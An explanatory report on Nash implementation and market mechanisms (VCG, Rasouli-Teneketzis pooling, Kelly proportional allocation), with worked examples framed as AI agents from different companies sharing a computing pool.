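# Nash implementation of a planner's optimum by market mechanisms, for AI agents that share resources

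## The planner's problem and what Nash implementation means

Nash implementation is part of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that lead participants with their own interests and private information to a chosen outcome. The designer writes the rules so that when each participant does the best it can given what the others do, the result is the one a fully informed planner would choose. Economists developed the theory mainly for markets and for public goods such as drainage or clean air. Engineers later applied it to electricity, wireless power and network bandwidth, and the same rules might coordinate AI agents that share a resource.

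Suppose four AI agents, each run by a different company, offer spare computing capacity to a shared pool, and users buy from the pool. Each agent has a private cost function, which gives the cost to its owner of supplying each amount, counting electricity, wear and delayed jobs. Neither the pool's operator nor the other agents know this function. The operator wants the right amount of computing to come from the right machines, while each agent tries to earn as much as it can.

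### The planner's problem

Rasouli and Teneketzis (2014), in *Electricity Pooling Markets with Strategic Producers Possessing Asymmetric Information I*, state the problem for power producers, and it carries over to the computing pool. Write eᵢ for the amount that agent i supplies, xᵢ for its capacity, Cᵢ(eᵢ) for its cost and u(d) for the value that users get from d units in all. A planner who knew every function would

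maximise u(e₁ + … + eₙ) − [C₁(e₁) + … + Cₙ(eₙ)], subject to 0 ≤ eᵢ ≤ xᵢ for every agent.

Because each additional unit is worth less to users than the last and costs its supplier more, the problem has exactly one solution, the planner's optimum.

For example, suppose the users' marginal value, or what one more unit is worth to them, is 20 − d dollars when they already have d units.

| Agent | Capacity | Cost of supplying e | Marginal cost | Amount at the planner's optimum |
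|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | e²/2 | e | 6 |
| B | 5 | e² | 2e | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2e² | 4e | 2 |
| D | 4 | 12e + e²/2 | 12 + e | 0 |

The total is 12 units, so one more unit would be worth 8 dollars to users. B and C each supply up to the point where their marginal cost is 8 dollars. A's marginal cost is only 6 dollars, so it would supply more if it had capacity left. D supplies nothing because its first unit would cost 12 dollars. The 12 units are worth 168 dollars to users and cost 42 dollars to supply, a difference of 126 dollars.

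The 8 dollars is the shadow price, the rate at which the best attainable total would rise if a little extra computing were available for free. This one price is enough to solve the whole problem. At a price of 8, users can do no better than buy 12 units, and each agent can do no better than supply the amount in the table. So under any other feasible plan, the users' value minus their payment at that price would be no higher, and neither would any agent's payment minus its cost. When these inequalities are added, the payments cancel because the agents receive what the users pay, so the other plan's value minus costs is no higher than 126.

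Nobody in the pool can work out the 8. The operator does not know the agents' cost functions, and an agent that knows its report will affect its income has a reason to misstate its costs.

### Messages, payments and equilibrium

A mechanism is a set of rules that specifies which messages the agents may send and how those messages determine an allocation and payments. The definition goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1960, according to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to the economics prize he shared. A message can be a price, a quantity, both, or an entire cost curve.

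The theory mostly assumes a quasi-linear payoff, meaning an agent's payoff is its value or cost plus money. A dollar is then worth the same to everyone, and payments between agents cancel in the total. In *Generalized Proportional Allocation Mechanism Design for Unicast Service on the Internet*, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2013) explain that this assumption lets the designer use money to penalise lying. Without such penalties, agents can gain by lying when the designer asks for their functions and solves the planner's problem with the answers.

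An agent's best response is the message that gives it the highest payoff, given the other agents' messages. A Nash equilibrium is a set of messages in which every agent is playing a best response, so no agent can gain by changing only its own message.

The equilibrium of an obvious mechanism need not be the planner's optimum. Suppose each agent in the pool names a quantity, and the operator sets the price at which users will buy the total. If the agents were price-taking, meaning that each ignored its own effect on the price, the price would be 8 dollars and they would supply the amounts in the table. But with only four agents, each knows that supplying less raises the price. In the Nash equilibrium, A supplies 4.9 units, B 3.3 and C 2.0, at a price of 9.84 dollars. All three earn more than they would under price-taking, but users lose about 20 dollars, and total surplus falls from 126 to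 121 dollars. The effect would fade with hundreds of small suppliers, but Healy and Mathevet, in *Designing Stable Mechanisms for Economic Environments*, call the price-taking assumption "tenuous" when agents are few, and give this as one reason to want a mechanism with a game-theoretic foundation.

Full implementation is a stronger requirement: every Nash equilibrium of the mechanism must give the planner's optimum. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2018), in *A General Mechanism Design Methodology for Social Utility Maximization with Linear Constraints*, contrast it with the usual practice of showing that at least one equilibrium is good, since the agents may end up in another. The mechanism of Rasouli and Teneketzis very nearly achieves full implementation. Every equilibrium gives the planner's optimum except a zero equilibrium, in which all agents propose zero price and zero quantity.

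Designers usually ask for two more properties. Budget balance means that all payments sum to zero, so the operator neither subsidises the pool nor profits from it. Some authors require only weak budget balance, which allows a surplus but no deficit. Individual rationality means that no agent ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. Without it, the companies may have no reason to connect their agents.

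### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a well-known way to get honest reports. Each agent reports its whole cost function, and the operator uses the reports to solve the planner's problem. The operator then pays each agent the users' value, minus the other agents' reported costs, minus the best total the pool could have reached without that agent.

B receives 38.4, which is the users' value of 168 minus the others' costs of 26 and minus 103.6, the best total possible without B. After B's true cost is subtracted, its payoff is the pool's entire total minus a number that B cannot influence. B therefore wants the operator to maximise the true total, and the operator will do so if B reports truthfully. This holds whatever the others report, so truth-telling is a dominant strategy, which is a stronger property than Nash equilibrium.

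The scheme's payments do not balance. A, B and C together receive about 114.7 dollars, while users who pay the shadow price for 12 units bring in 96. The operator could charge users the full amount if they are passive and their value is public knowledge, but they would then pay about 9.56 dollars a unit for computing whose marginal cost is 8. When every participant is strategic, there is no passive party to charge. The Academy describes the same defect in the public-goods case, where tax revenue generally fails to match the cost of the project and returning any surplus to the participants would destroy their incentive to be honest. There is little room to fix this with a different scheme. Holmstrom (1979) recounts a proof by Green and Laffont that, when preferences can take any form, only schemes of this kind make truth-telling dominant in the planner's problem, and studies how far the result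 holds for narrower sets of preferences.

VCG also requires each agent to send a function. This is easy enough for the formulas in the table, but Sharma and Teneketzis (2012) point out in *Local public good provisioning in networks* that a general cost curve requires an infinitely large message space. Other researchers have cut the message to one number per user, but Sinha and Anastasopoulos note that these versions cannot guarantee full implementation.

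Even ordinary VCG can have bad equilibria besides the honest one. For a single indivisible item, VCG is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one agent values a computing slot at 10 and another values it at 5. If the second bids 20 and the first bids 0, the wrong agent gets the slot for nothing. Neither can gain by changing its bid, since the first would have to pay 20 to win a slot it values at 10. Healy and Mathevet report that in laboratory tests of VCG, people who adjusted step by step sometimes settled on undesirable equilibria.

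### From Groves and Ledyard to Maskin

Economists turned to Nash equilibrium because requiring dominant strategies had proved too restrictive. In 1972 Hurwicz showed that in a standard exchange economy no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy, leave nobody worse off and still reach an efficient outcome. Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement, and in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation* (1982) Laffont and Maskin judged the results for it "more encouraging".

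The first such scheme came from Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*. It is a tax scheme whose equilibria are efficient even though consumers can understate their wish for a public good to try to free-ride on others' contributions. *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods* (1980), their sequel, proved that such equilibria exist for a wide class of economies. Healy and Mathevet point out that the scheme is not individually rational. Page and Tassier (2008) proved that it can also have many stable but inefficient equilibria at the edges of the message space, although a large enough penalty in the tax can remove them.

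Hurwicz fixed the first weakness in 1979 with a mechanism that is individually rational and balances the budget. He also proved that, under a mild continuity condition, a mechanism whose equilibria are efficient and individually rational must reproduce the allocations of a competitive market or, for public goods, the Lindahl allocation, in which each person pays a personal price. This limits the designer's choice of payments. In the pool, it means paying A, B and C the shadow price of 8 for each unit.

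Eric Maskin gave the first general account of which goals Nash equilibrium can implement, in work that began circulating in 1977. His condition, monotonicity, requires a rule that picks an outcome to keep picking it when preferences change, unless someone comes to prefer an alternative that they did not prefer to it before. Every rule that Nash equilibrium can implement satisfies monotonicity. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1998) shows that, with three or more participants, Nash equilibrium can implement any rule that satisfies both monotonicity and a mild condition called no veto power.

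### Equilibrium among agents that do not know each other's costs

In Maskin's general construction, each participant announces the preferences of every participant, according to *Strategy Space Reduction in the Maskin - Williams Theorem*, a University of Minnesota working paper. This makes sense only if participants know each other's preferences. A similar problem arises throughout Nash implementation. An agent's best response depends on what the others do, and to predict that, the agent would seem to need their cost functions, which the designer assumed were private.

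One reading of Nash equilibrium applies it only to cases where the agents know one another. Moore and Repullo (1988) give the example of a manager who designs an incentive scheme for a team whose employees all know their working conditions, though the manager does not. This reading may suit AI agents that one company runs on one cluster with shared logs, but it does not suit agents with different owners in a common pool.

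The other reading, which is the usual defence, treats equilibrium as the point where a process of adjustment comes to rest. Sinha and Anastasopoulos trace this reading to Groves and Ledyard and to Reichelstein and Reiter's *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces* (1988), a study of mechanisms "whose stationary messages have the Nash property". Sharma and Teneketzis also adopt it, and quote the same work's description of users who "grope their way to a stationary message".

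The quantity game shows how this can happen without anyone knowing anyone else's costs. Each agent starts at its planner's amount and, in every round, chooses its best response to the quantities the others named in the previous round. B goes from 4 units to 3, then to 3.42, then to 3.21, and converges to its equilibrium amount of 3.28. It uses only the users' demand, the others' total and its own cost. The quantity game's equilibrium differs from the planner's optimum, and Nash implementation aims to choose rules whose only equilibrium is that optimum.

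Sinha and Anastasopoulos rely on this defence in their 2013 paper but call it "weak in our opinion". They consider the issue a serious problem for the entire line of research, and think a Bayesian formulation, in which agents hold probabilities over each other's types, would be more appropriate. But Sharma and Teneketzis reject that formulation for their network because its users have no prior beliefs about one another. The best-known Bayesian mechanism, which Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published in 1979, balances the budget, but the Academy notes that once participants know their own type, some wish they had stayed out.

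The defence is also limited. If agents that look for improvements stop adjusting, they must be at a Nash equilibrium, and full implementation then delivers the planner's optimum, but this does not guarantee that they will stop. Costs and demand also have to stay fixed while the agents adjust, an assumption that Sharma and Teneketzis make explicit. Allocations take effect during this adjustment too. In their 2018 paper, Sinha and Anastasopoulos therefore argue that a mechanism for learning agents must respect capacity limits in every round, since a network link cannot exceed its capacity while the bidders are still learning.

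Rasouli and Teneketzis raise a deeper objection to their own mechanism, which includes no procedure for reaching its equilibria. In any such procedure, an agent can send whatever message benefits it, and the others may be unable to tell whether it is following the procedure. In the quantity game, if B refuses to move from 3.7 units, A and C adjust to it, and B earns 21.8 dollars instead of the 21.5 it would earn at the Nash equilibrium. The agents stop adjusting at a point that is not an equilibrium because B has looked more than one round ahead. In 2014, Rasouli and Teneketzis knew of no procedure that gave strategic agents a reason to follow it at every step, and they called finding one a major open problem.

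A learned agent is an AI system whose behaviour comes from training, such as a language-model agent or a reinforcement learner, which adjusts by trial and reward. An implementation theorem does not constrain how such an agent revises its messages from one round to the next. The agent may move steadily toward better replies, or it may cycle, stop exploring too early, or hold out as B did. When costs are private, this behaviour determines whether a pool with a provably good equilibrium reaches it.

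## A mechanism for suppliers with private costs, and its proof

In Rasouli and Teneketzis's mechanism, each supplier proposes only a quantity and a price. The supplier produces the quantity it proposes, but the price it receives comes from another supplier's proposal. In the conference version, *Electricity Pooling Markets with Elastic Demand*, Rasouli and Teneketzis (2014) claim individual rationality, budget balance and the planner's optimum at every equilibrium except the zero equilibrium. They also claim that the equilibrium price equals the marginal cost of production.

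The suppliers in the model are power producers, but they could also be AI agents that offer computing capacity for the next hour. The model assumes more than three suppliers. Their capacities are public, while their cost functions are private and start at zero. The users are passive. At a price p they buy D(p), the amount at which one more unit is worth exactly p to them. The operator knows the demand function D.

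### The payment rule

Put the suppliers in a ring, so that supplier i + 1 is the neighbour of supplier i and supplier 1 is the neighbour of supplier N. Each supplier i proposes a quantity eᵢ, no larger than its capacity, and a price pᵢ, which cannot be negative. It then supplies eᵢ and receives

tᵢ = pᵢ₊₁eᵢ − (pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁)² − pᵢ₊₁²ζ² + (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₂)².

Here ζ is the imbalance, the difference between what users demand at the average proposed price and what the suppliers offer in total.

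| Term | Name | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| pᵢ₊₁eᵢ | Revenue | Pays supplier i at its neighbour's price, so it cannot raise its own price |
| −(pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁)² | Price-gap penalty | Costs supplier i money if its price differs from its neighbour's |
| −pᵢ₊₁²ζ² | Imbalance penalty | Costs every supplier money if total supply differs from demand |
| +(pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₂)² | Rebate | Gives supplier i the price-gap penalty that its neighbour pays, an amount it cannot influence |

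In the computing pool of the previous section, the ring runs from A to B, C, D and back to A. A receives the price B proposes, B receives the price C proposes, and so on. At the planner's optimum all four propose 8 dollars, including D, which supplies nothing. Every penalty is then zero, and A, B and C receive 48, 32 and 16 dollars. These payments add up to 96 dollars, which is what users owe for 12 units at 8 dollars. Under VCG the same three agents would receive about 114.7 dollars in total.

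The rule removes the incentive to withhold supply that undermined the quantity game, because B receives the price C proposes regardless of what B does. If B offers 3.7 units instead of 4 and the others change nothing, its revenue minus cost falls from 16 to 15.91 dollars, and the imbalance penalty subtracts another 5.76 dollars. This protection depends on B and C having separate interests, since a common owner could use C's proposal to raise B's revenue.

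The penalties are squares of prices and quantities, so their size depends on the units the operator chooses. The proof below still works if the operator multiplies the imbalance penalty by any positive constant, or multiplies the price-gap penalty and the rebate by a common positive constant. These constants do affect how much an agent loses by a mistake, which matters for agents that learn by trial and error.

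Each supplier in this mechanism submits only two numbers, whereas in the supply-function auctions common in electricity markets, each producer submits its whole cost curve and the operator dispatches the cheapest offers first. *An Efficient Market Design for Electricity Networks with Strategic Users* (Rasouli and Teneketzis, 2019) compares these auctions with Cournot auctions, in which producers compete in quantities as the agents did in the quantity game. Both types of auction balance the budget and leave nobody worse off, but neither gives the planner's optimum in equilibrium.

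### Why equilibria with positive prices are optimal

The proof starts from the equilibrium condition that no supplier can gain by changing its price slightly, sums these conditions over all suppliers in the ring, and then turns to the quantities.

Let z be demand at the average price minus total supply. It is positive when users want more than the suppliers offer, and ζ² = z². If supplier i raises its proposed price slightly, the average price rises by 1/N as much, and demand changes at the rate D′, which is negative. Supplier i's payoff therefore changes at the rate

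−2(pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁) − 2pᵢ₊₁² · z · D′/N.

At an equilibrium with a positive pᵢ this rate must be zero, or the supplier would gain by moving its price up or down.

Now add the N conditions together. The price differences (p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + … + (pₙ − p₁) cancel, because every price appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

−(2/N) · z · D′ · (p₁² + … + pₙ²) = 0.

Since D′ is negative and the squares are positive, z must be zero, so supply equals demand. Substituting z = 0 into each separate condition gives pᵢ = pᵢ₊₁, so all suppliers propose the same price p. Users buy until one more unit is worth p, so p equals their marginal value.

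When supplier i offers a slightly larger quantity, its payoff changes at the rate pᵢ₊₁ − C′ᵢ(eᵢ) + 2pᵢ₊₁²z, where C′ᵢ is its marginal cost. With z = 0 and a common price p, this rate is p − C′ᵢ(eᵢ). So each supplier produces until its marginal cost equals the price, except that a supplier at full capacity may have a marginal cost below the price, as A does in the pool, and an idle supplier may have one above it, as D does. The planner's optimum satisfies the same conditions. The planner's problem has only one solution, so the equilibrium quantities must be that solution.

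This shows that any equilibrium with positive prices is optimal, but not that one exists. To see that one does, suppose that A, C and D send the planner's quantities for them and a price of 8 dollars. B's payoff is then 8e − e², minus two penalties, plus a rebate B cannot affect. Since 8e − e² is largest at 4 units, and both penalties are zero when B offers 4 units at 8 dollars, no other message gives B a higher payoff. The same argument works for every supplier and every set of cost functions in the model.

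It also follows that no supplier loses by taking part. Because marginal cost rises with output, producing e units costs less than e times the marginal cost of the last one, so a supplier paid at least that marginal cost for every unit makes a profit. An idle supplier receives and pays nothing.

The summing step requires demand to respond to price at every price that suppliers might propose. If users' value is 40√d, as in the paper's worked example, demand always responds. In the pool, users stop buying at 20 dollars, so the operator has to keep using the formula D(p) = 20 − p above that price, even though it gives negative numbers. If the operator recorded zero demand instead, D′ would be zero there and nothing would pull the prices down. It would then also be an equilibrium for all four agents to propose 100 dollars and offer about 0.005 units in total.

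Earlier work in the same line applies the summing step to bandwidth. In the mechanism of Kakhbod and Teneketzis (2013), in *Correction to "An Efficient Game Form for Unicast Service Provisioning"*, users request bandwidth and propose a price for each link on their route. Adding the price conditions over the users of one link shows that, in equilibrium, their combined requests cannot exceed its capacity and the link has a positive price only when it is full. The correction was necessary because Nash implementation required the payment rule to be differentiable with respect to the allocations, and the rule they published in 2012 was not. They credit Anastasopoulos with finding the error. The electricity rule avoids this problem because it uses the square of the imbalance, which has no kink at zero, instead of its absolute size, which does.

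### The zero equilibrium

Suppose every other supplier proposes a price of zero and a quantity of zero. Supplier i then receives nothing for its output, because its neighbour's price is zero. The imbalance penalty is zero for the same reason, however many users go unserved, and the rebate is also zero. Supplier i's payoff is therefore −Cᵢ(eᵢ) − pᵢ². Any production or positive price lowers this payoff, so its best reply is also to propose a price and quantity of zero.

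No equilibrium has some prices at zero and others positive. If one did, some supplier proposing zero would have a neighbour proposing a positive price. The supplier would want to raise its price to close that gap, and only a large enough excess of supply could stop it, since a higher price would reduce demand and increase the excess. But when supply exceeds demand, the price conditions require each positive price in the ring to be followed by a higher one. Every price around the ring must then be positive, including the first supplier's, which contradicts the assumption that it proposed zero. So if any price is zero, all of them are, and at a price of zero nobody produces.

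Everyone who trades at the planner's optimum is better off there than at zero, and nobody is worse off. In the pool, A earns 30 dollars, B 16 and C 8, and users get 72 dollars more in value than they pay. D gets nothing in either case. These gains total 126 dollars, which are lost if the agents stay at zero. No agent can escape alone, because one that proposes a positive price raises its predecessor's revenue and pays the price-gap penalty itself. The existence of the zero equilibrium does not establish whether learning agents would get stuck in it.

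The zero equilibrium exists because the imbalance penalty is weighted by a price. Suppose the operator instead used a fixed weight and charged each supplier one dollar times ζ². If all messages in the pool were zero, each agent would owe 400 dollars, because users demand 20 units at a price of zero. An agent could reduce this charge by raising its price slightly, since the saving would be proportional to the rise while the price-gap penalty would grow only with its square. The zero messages would therefore no longer be an equilibrium. Zero prices with demand fully met would not be an equilibrium either, because agents would be producing for nothing. The summing argument then leaves only the planner's optimum, provided that demand at a price of zero is finite. However, agents who failed to coordinate could owe large sums without having traded anything.

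### The four-supplier example, corrected

Rasouli and Teneketzis illustrate the mechanism with four suppliers, each with a capacity of 2, and users who value d units at 40√d dollars. They mistakenly report a price of 9.35 dollars at which supplier 4 produces nothing, although its first unit costs only about 5 dollars. The correction that follows is this report's own.

The users' marginal value is 20/√d. Setting this equal to the price p gives a demand of 400/p². The formula printed in the paper, p²/1600, would make users buy more as the price rises. At a given price, each supplier produces until its marginal cost reaches the price or it runs out of capacity.

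| Supplier | Cost | Marginal cost | Output at price p | Published output | Corrected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2e + e² | 2 + 2e | (p − 2)/2, at most 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3e + e³ | 3 + 3e² | √((p − 3)/3) | 1.5 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 4e + e⁴ | 4 + 4e³ | ∛((p − 4)/4) | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 5e + e² | 5 + 2e | (p − 5)/2, at most 2 | 0 | 1.60 |

At 9.35 dollars, the formulas give a total supply of about 6.56 units, because supplier 4 would want to use its whole capacity. Users would buy only 4.58 units, so the price has to fall until supply equals demand, at about 8.21 dollars and 5.94 units.

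The published quantities add up to 4.6 units. Users value these at 85.79 dollars and suppliers spend 21.74 dollars to produce them, so welfare is 64.05 dollars. At the corrected solution, users value the quantities at 97.47 dollars and the four suppliers spend 8.00, 6.24, 5.14 and 10.59 dollars, or 29.97 in all, so welfare is 67.5 dollars. The published solution falls short of the optimum by about 3.45 dollars.

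The correction also lowers the earnings of suppliers 1, 2 and 3, from the published 10.7, 6.2 and 4.45 dollars to 8.41, 4.57 and 3.21. Supplier 4 earns 2.57 dollars instead of nothing, and the users' gain rises from 43.2 to 48.7.

The published solution could not be an equilibrium of the mechanism either, because if the other three suppliers exactly met demand at 9.35 dollars, supplier 4 could earn roughly 5 cents by offering about 0.025 units. If it offered more than about 0.05 units, the imbalance penalty would exceed what it earned. A single supplier can therefore detect the error but correct very little of it, so suppliers would have to adjust their quantities in small steps or together.

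A second example in the paper has a similar problem. It is meant to show a case where producing nothing is optimal, and it keeps the same suppliers but changes the users' value to 100 − (d − 10)² for up to 10 units. The first unit is then worth almost 20 dollars to users and costs supplier 1 about 2 dollars, so the optimum is not zero but about 5.91 units, at a price of 8.17 dollars. Producing nothing would be optimal only if the first unit were worth less than 2 dollars to users.

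Neither mistake affects the theorems. Rasouli and Teneketzis had no procedure for computing equilibria, so in their examples they solved the planner's problem directly and relied on the proof that the equilibrium matches its solution. The examples therefore do not test how the mechanism behaves when agents send messages to it.

### The budget away from equilibrium

Budget balance is simple at the planner's optimum, because the penalties and rebates are all zero and users pay the common price. Away from it, the price-gap penalties still cancel, since each one goes to another supplier as a rebate. The imbalance penalties do not. Adding up the payments to all suppliers gives

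(p₂e₁ + p₃e₂ + … + p₁eₙ) − ζ²(p₁² + … + pₙ²).

Rasouli and Teneketzis call the budget balanced at every set of messages because the demand side pays this total, whatever it comes to.

For example, suppose everyone in the pool is at the planner's optimum except B, who proposes $9 instead of $8. The average price rises to $8.25 and demand falls to 11.75 units, but the agents still supply 12.

| Agent | Revenue | Price-gap penalty | Imbalance penalty | Rebate | Payment |
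|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 1 | 5.06 | 1 | 48.94 |
| B | 32 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 27 |
| C | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −3 |

B loses 5 dollars through its mistake, but C also loses 4 dollars, and D has to pay 3 dollars although it supplies nothing and made no mistake. Individual rationality holds only at equilibrium. The suppliers receive 84.94 dollars in total. Twelve units at the average price would cost 99 dollars, so the users keep a windfall of 14.06 dollars.

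The payments to suppliers can also exceed what the users owe at the average price. If B proposes 9 dollars and C proposes 7, the average price is still 8 and supply equals demand, so there is no imbalance penalty. But A, the largest supplier, now receives B's high price, and the four payments total 98 dollars, while 12 units at the average price cost 96. Either the users pay more than the price the operator quoted them, or the operator makes up the 2 dollars. If the pool's users are AI agents with interests of their own, no passive party would absorb such differences, and the users might change their requests to profit from them.

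A mechanism can avoid this by balancing the payments among its participants. Sharma and Teneketzis do so for networks in which one user's action affects several others, as when a signal sent to one phone interferes with nearby phones. As long as each action affects at least three users, their payments sum to zero for every set of messages, at equilibrium or not, so the operator only redistributes money.

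### Fixed demand

Electricity users often do not respond to price at peak hours, which gives suppliers a lot of control over it. In the companion paper, Rasouli and Teneketzis repeat an example from the economist Severin Borenstein: when meeting demand takes 97 percent of all generators, even a firm with 6 percent of capacity has great power over the price. A computing pool could have the same problem if its users had jobs that must run before a deadline.

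The companion paper fixes demand at a known amount D₀ and changes the payment to

tᵢ = pᵢ₊₁eᵢ − (pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁)² − 2pᵢζ²,

where ζ is now the difference between D₀ and total supply. The imbalance penalty depends on the supplier's own price because its price no longer affects demand. If the neighbour's price stood there instead, ζ would drop out of the price conditions and nothing would force supply to equal demand. With the supplier's own price, each condition becomes −2(pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁) − 2ζ² = 0. The price differences again cancel in the sum, which leaves −2Nζ² = 0, so supply must equal D₀. The rest of the proof is the same as before.

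The new rule has no rebate. Rasouli and Teneketzis explain that when demand responds to price, users should pay exactly the price times the quantity, so the suppliers have to exchange the price-gap penalties among themselves. Users with fixed demand will pay whatever the total is, and they can receive the penalties too.

The mechanism still has an equilibrium in which all messages are zero. A supplier that proposes a price of zero pays no imbalance penalty, even if none of D₀ is served. The planner's problem has a single solution, and Rasouli and Teneketzis conclude that the mechanism has exactly two equilibria, the zero equilibrium and the optimal one.

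That count fails if D₀ equals the suppliers' total capacity, which the assumptions allow. Every supplier then produces at full capacity, and any common price at or above the highest marginal cost is an equilibrium. The quantities are still optimal, but the rule doesn't limit what users pay. If some supplier is producing but has even a little capacity left, its marginal cost fixes the price. The mechanism therefore handles the firm in Borenstein's example, but not a complete shortage.

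The example in the companion paper repeats the earlier mistake. It uses the same four suppliers and a demand of 4 units, and leaves supplier 4 idle at a price of 6.5 dollars. Solving it again gives a price of about 5.78 dollars and quantities of about 1.89, 0.96, 0.76 and 0.39. The total cost is 16.59 dollars instead of 16.88, and supplier 1 no longer runs at full capacity.

### Extensions to networks

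Both 2014 papers assume that any supplier can serve any user. Real power lines have limited capacity, and power spreads over them according to physical laws, so production at one point restricts what is possible at others. The 2019 mechanism of Rasouli and Teneketzis accounts for this and also lets consumers act strategically. Each participant proposes prices and operating angles for its own place in the network and for neighboring places. The operator averages the proposed angles, which determine the power flows. For each angle, a participant pays or receives the difference between two other participants' price proposals.

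These price differences cancel around the ring, much as they did in the proof. But a participant also pays a penalty when its proposed angles differ from its neighbour's, and nobody gets that money back, so Rasouli and Teneketzis claim budget balance only at equilibrium. They still had no procedure for reaching an equilibrium.

Rayati and Teneketzis (2022) offered one for a modified mechanism in *Electricity Market Design and Implementation*. The operator publishes a simple stand-in for a cost function, and each producer sends a weight that makes it steeper or flatter. Consumers send weights for a stand-in for their value. The operator then solves the planner's problem with these functions, so even a poorly chosen message leads to an allocation the network can carry. In the 2014 mechanism, suppliers produce whatever they propose, so the total may not match demand.

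Each participant also proposes a price and faces the average of the others' proposed prices. The penalty depends on how a participant's proposal compares with the shadow price in the operator's solution, whereas the 2014 rule compares it with a neighbour's proposal. Participants can therefore no longer avoid the penalty by all proposing zero when the shadow price is positive. Rayati and Teneketzis prove that every equilibrium is optimal, with no exception for zero prices.

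In each round of their procedure, the operator announces the allocation and the shadow prices. Each producer then resets its weight so that the slope of its stand-in matches its true marginal cost at the allocated amount, and consumers adjust theirs in the same way. Everyone also proposes the announced shadow prices. Rayati and Teneketzis prove that this procedure converges to an equilibrium if the cost and value functions meet certain conditions on slope and curvature at zero. Their case study, a network with three nodes and three agents, does not meet these conditions, and they had to modify the procedure to make it converge. The theorem covers only participants who apply the update formulas in every round.

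## Mechanisms for dividing a fixed resource

When the amount of a resource is already fixed, the planner only has to decide who gets it. A data centre has a certain number of processor-hours tonight, a network link carries a certain number of bits per second, and agents with different owners compete for shares. Each agent i now has a private value function Uᵢ instead of a private cost function, so Uᵢ(xᵢ) is what an amount xᵢ is worth to its owner in dollars. If C units are available, the planner's problem is to

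maximise U₁(x₁) + … + Uₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ C.

At the planner's optimum, all agents that receive some of the resource have the same marginal value for it, which is its shadow price. An agent that receives none values its first unit at no more than that price.

### The Kelly mechanism

Frank Kelly proposed the best-known mechanism for this problem in 1997. Each agent bids a sum of money, pays that sum, and receives a share of the resource equal to its bid divided by the total of all bids. If the bids add up to W and there are C units of the resource, every agent in effect pays the same price, W/C per unit. Each agent sends one number and gets one number back, the price. *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2009) points out that the operator does not need to know how many agents are bidding. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism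 for Divisible Resources* (2015) reports that several distributed systems have used the mechanism to allocate computing resources.

Kelly showed that the mechanism gives the planner's optimum if agents are price-taking, meaning that they treat the price as unaffected by their own bids. Such an agent buys until its marginal value equals the price. Since all agents face the same price, their marginal values are equal, as the planner's optimum requires. Price-taking was a plausible assumption for internet traffic. *Revenue and Stability of a Mechanism for Efficient Allocation* (Yang and Hajek, 2006) explains that the competing programs were part of computers' operating systems, and that few users tampered with them. A company that trains its own agent to maximise profit removes this safeguard, because the agent can learn that its bids move the price.

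Suppose C = 1 and an agent holds a share x at a price p. If it bids a little more, its share grows, but the price also rises on the share it already had. Each additional unit therefore costs it p/(1 − x) instead of p, and in equilibrium its marginal value equals that cost. Because the cost rises with x, agents with larger shares hold back more in their bidding.

For example, suppose one agent values the whole resource at 2 dollars, another values it at 1 dollar, and each values any fraction of it proportionally. The planner would give everything to the first agent, for a total value of 2 dollars. In the Nash equilibrium, the agents bid 4/9 and 2/9 of a dollar, so the price is 2/3 of a dollar and they receive 2/3 and 1/3 of the resource. At the margin, more of the resource would cost the first agent 2 dollars per unit and the second 1 dollar, which is what it is worth to each, so neither wants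 to change its bid. The total value is 5/3 dollars, or 83 percent of the optimum. The first agent earns 8/9 of a dollar in this equilibrium, but would earn nothing in the efficient outcome, where as a price-taker it would pay 2 dollars for a resource it values at 2 dollars.

### The 3/4 bound

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the equilibrium reaches at least 3/4 of the best possible value, for any number of agents, as long as no agent's marginal value rises with its share. Their original paper, *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (2004), extends the bound to networks in which users bid separately for each link. Yang and Hajek note that an equilibrium may not exist if users submit only one bid for their whole route.

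The worst case has one agent that values the resource at 1 dollar per unit and very many that value it at 1/2. With a single rival, this is the example above at half scale, and the equilibrium reaches 83.3 percent of the optimum. With ten rivals it reaches 76.2 percent, and with a hundred, 75.1 percent. When there are many rivals, each has almost no effect on the price, and together they bid it up to 1/2. The first agent then stops at half the resource, where another unit would cost it 1 dollar, as much as the unit is worth to it. The other half goes to agents that value it half as much, so the total value is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 of the optimum. The loss grows as small agents join because the large agent keeps a large share, whereas in the quantity game of the first section it would fade with many small suppliers.

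*A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis, 2026) gives a short proof that no case is worse. Let g be the highest marginal value of any agent at equilibrium, and x the share of the agent that has it, counting the whole resource as 1. The equilibrium reaches the smallest fraction of the optimum when each agent's value is proportional to its share, and the optimum is then g. The agent with share x contributes gx. Each unit of the rest is worth at least the price, which is g(1 − x), so the rest contributes at least g(1 − x)². The equilibrium therefore reaches at least x + (1 − x)² of the optimum. This fraction is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

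The loss is usually much smaller when marginal values fall as shares grow. If the two agents valued a share x at 2√x and √x, the planner would give them 0.8 and 0.2. The Kelly mechanism would give them 0.61 and 0.39, which achieves 97.9 percent of the optimal total value.

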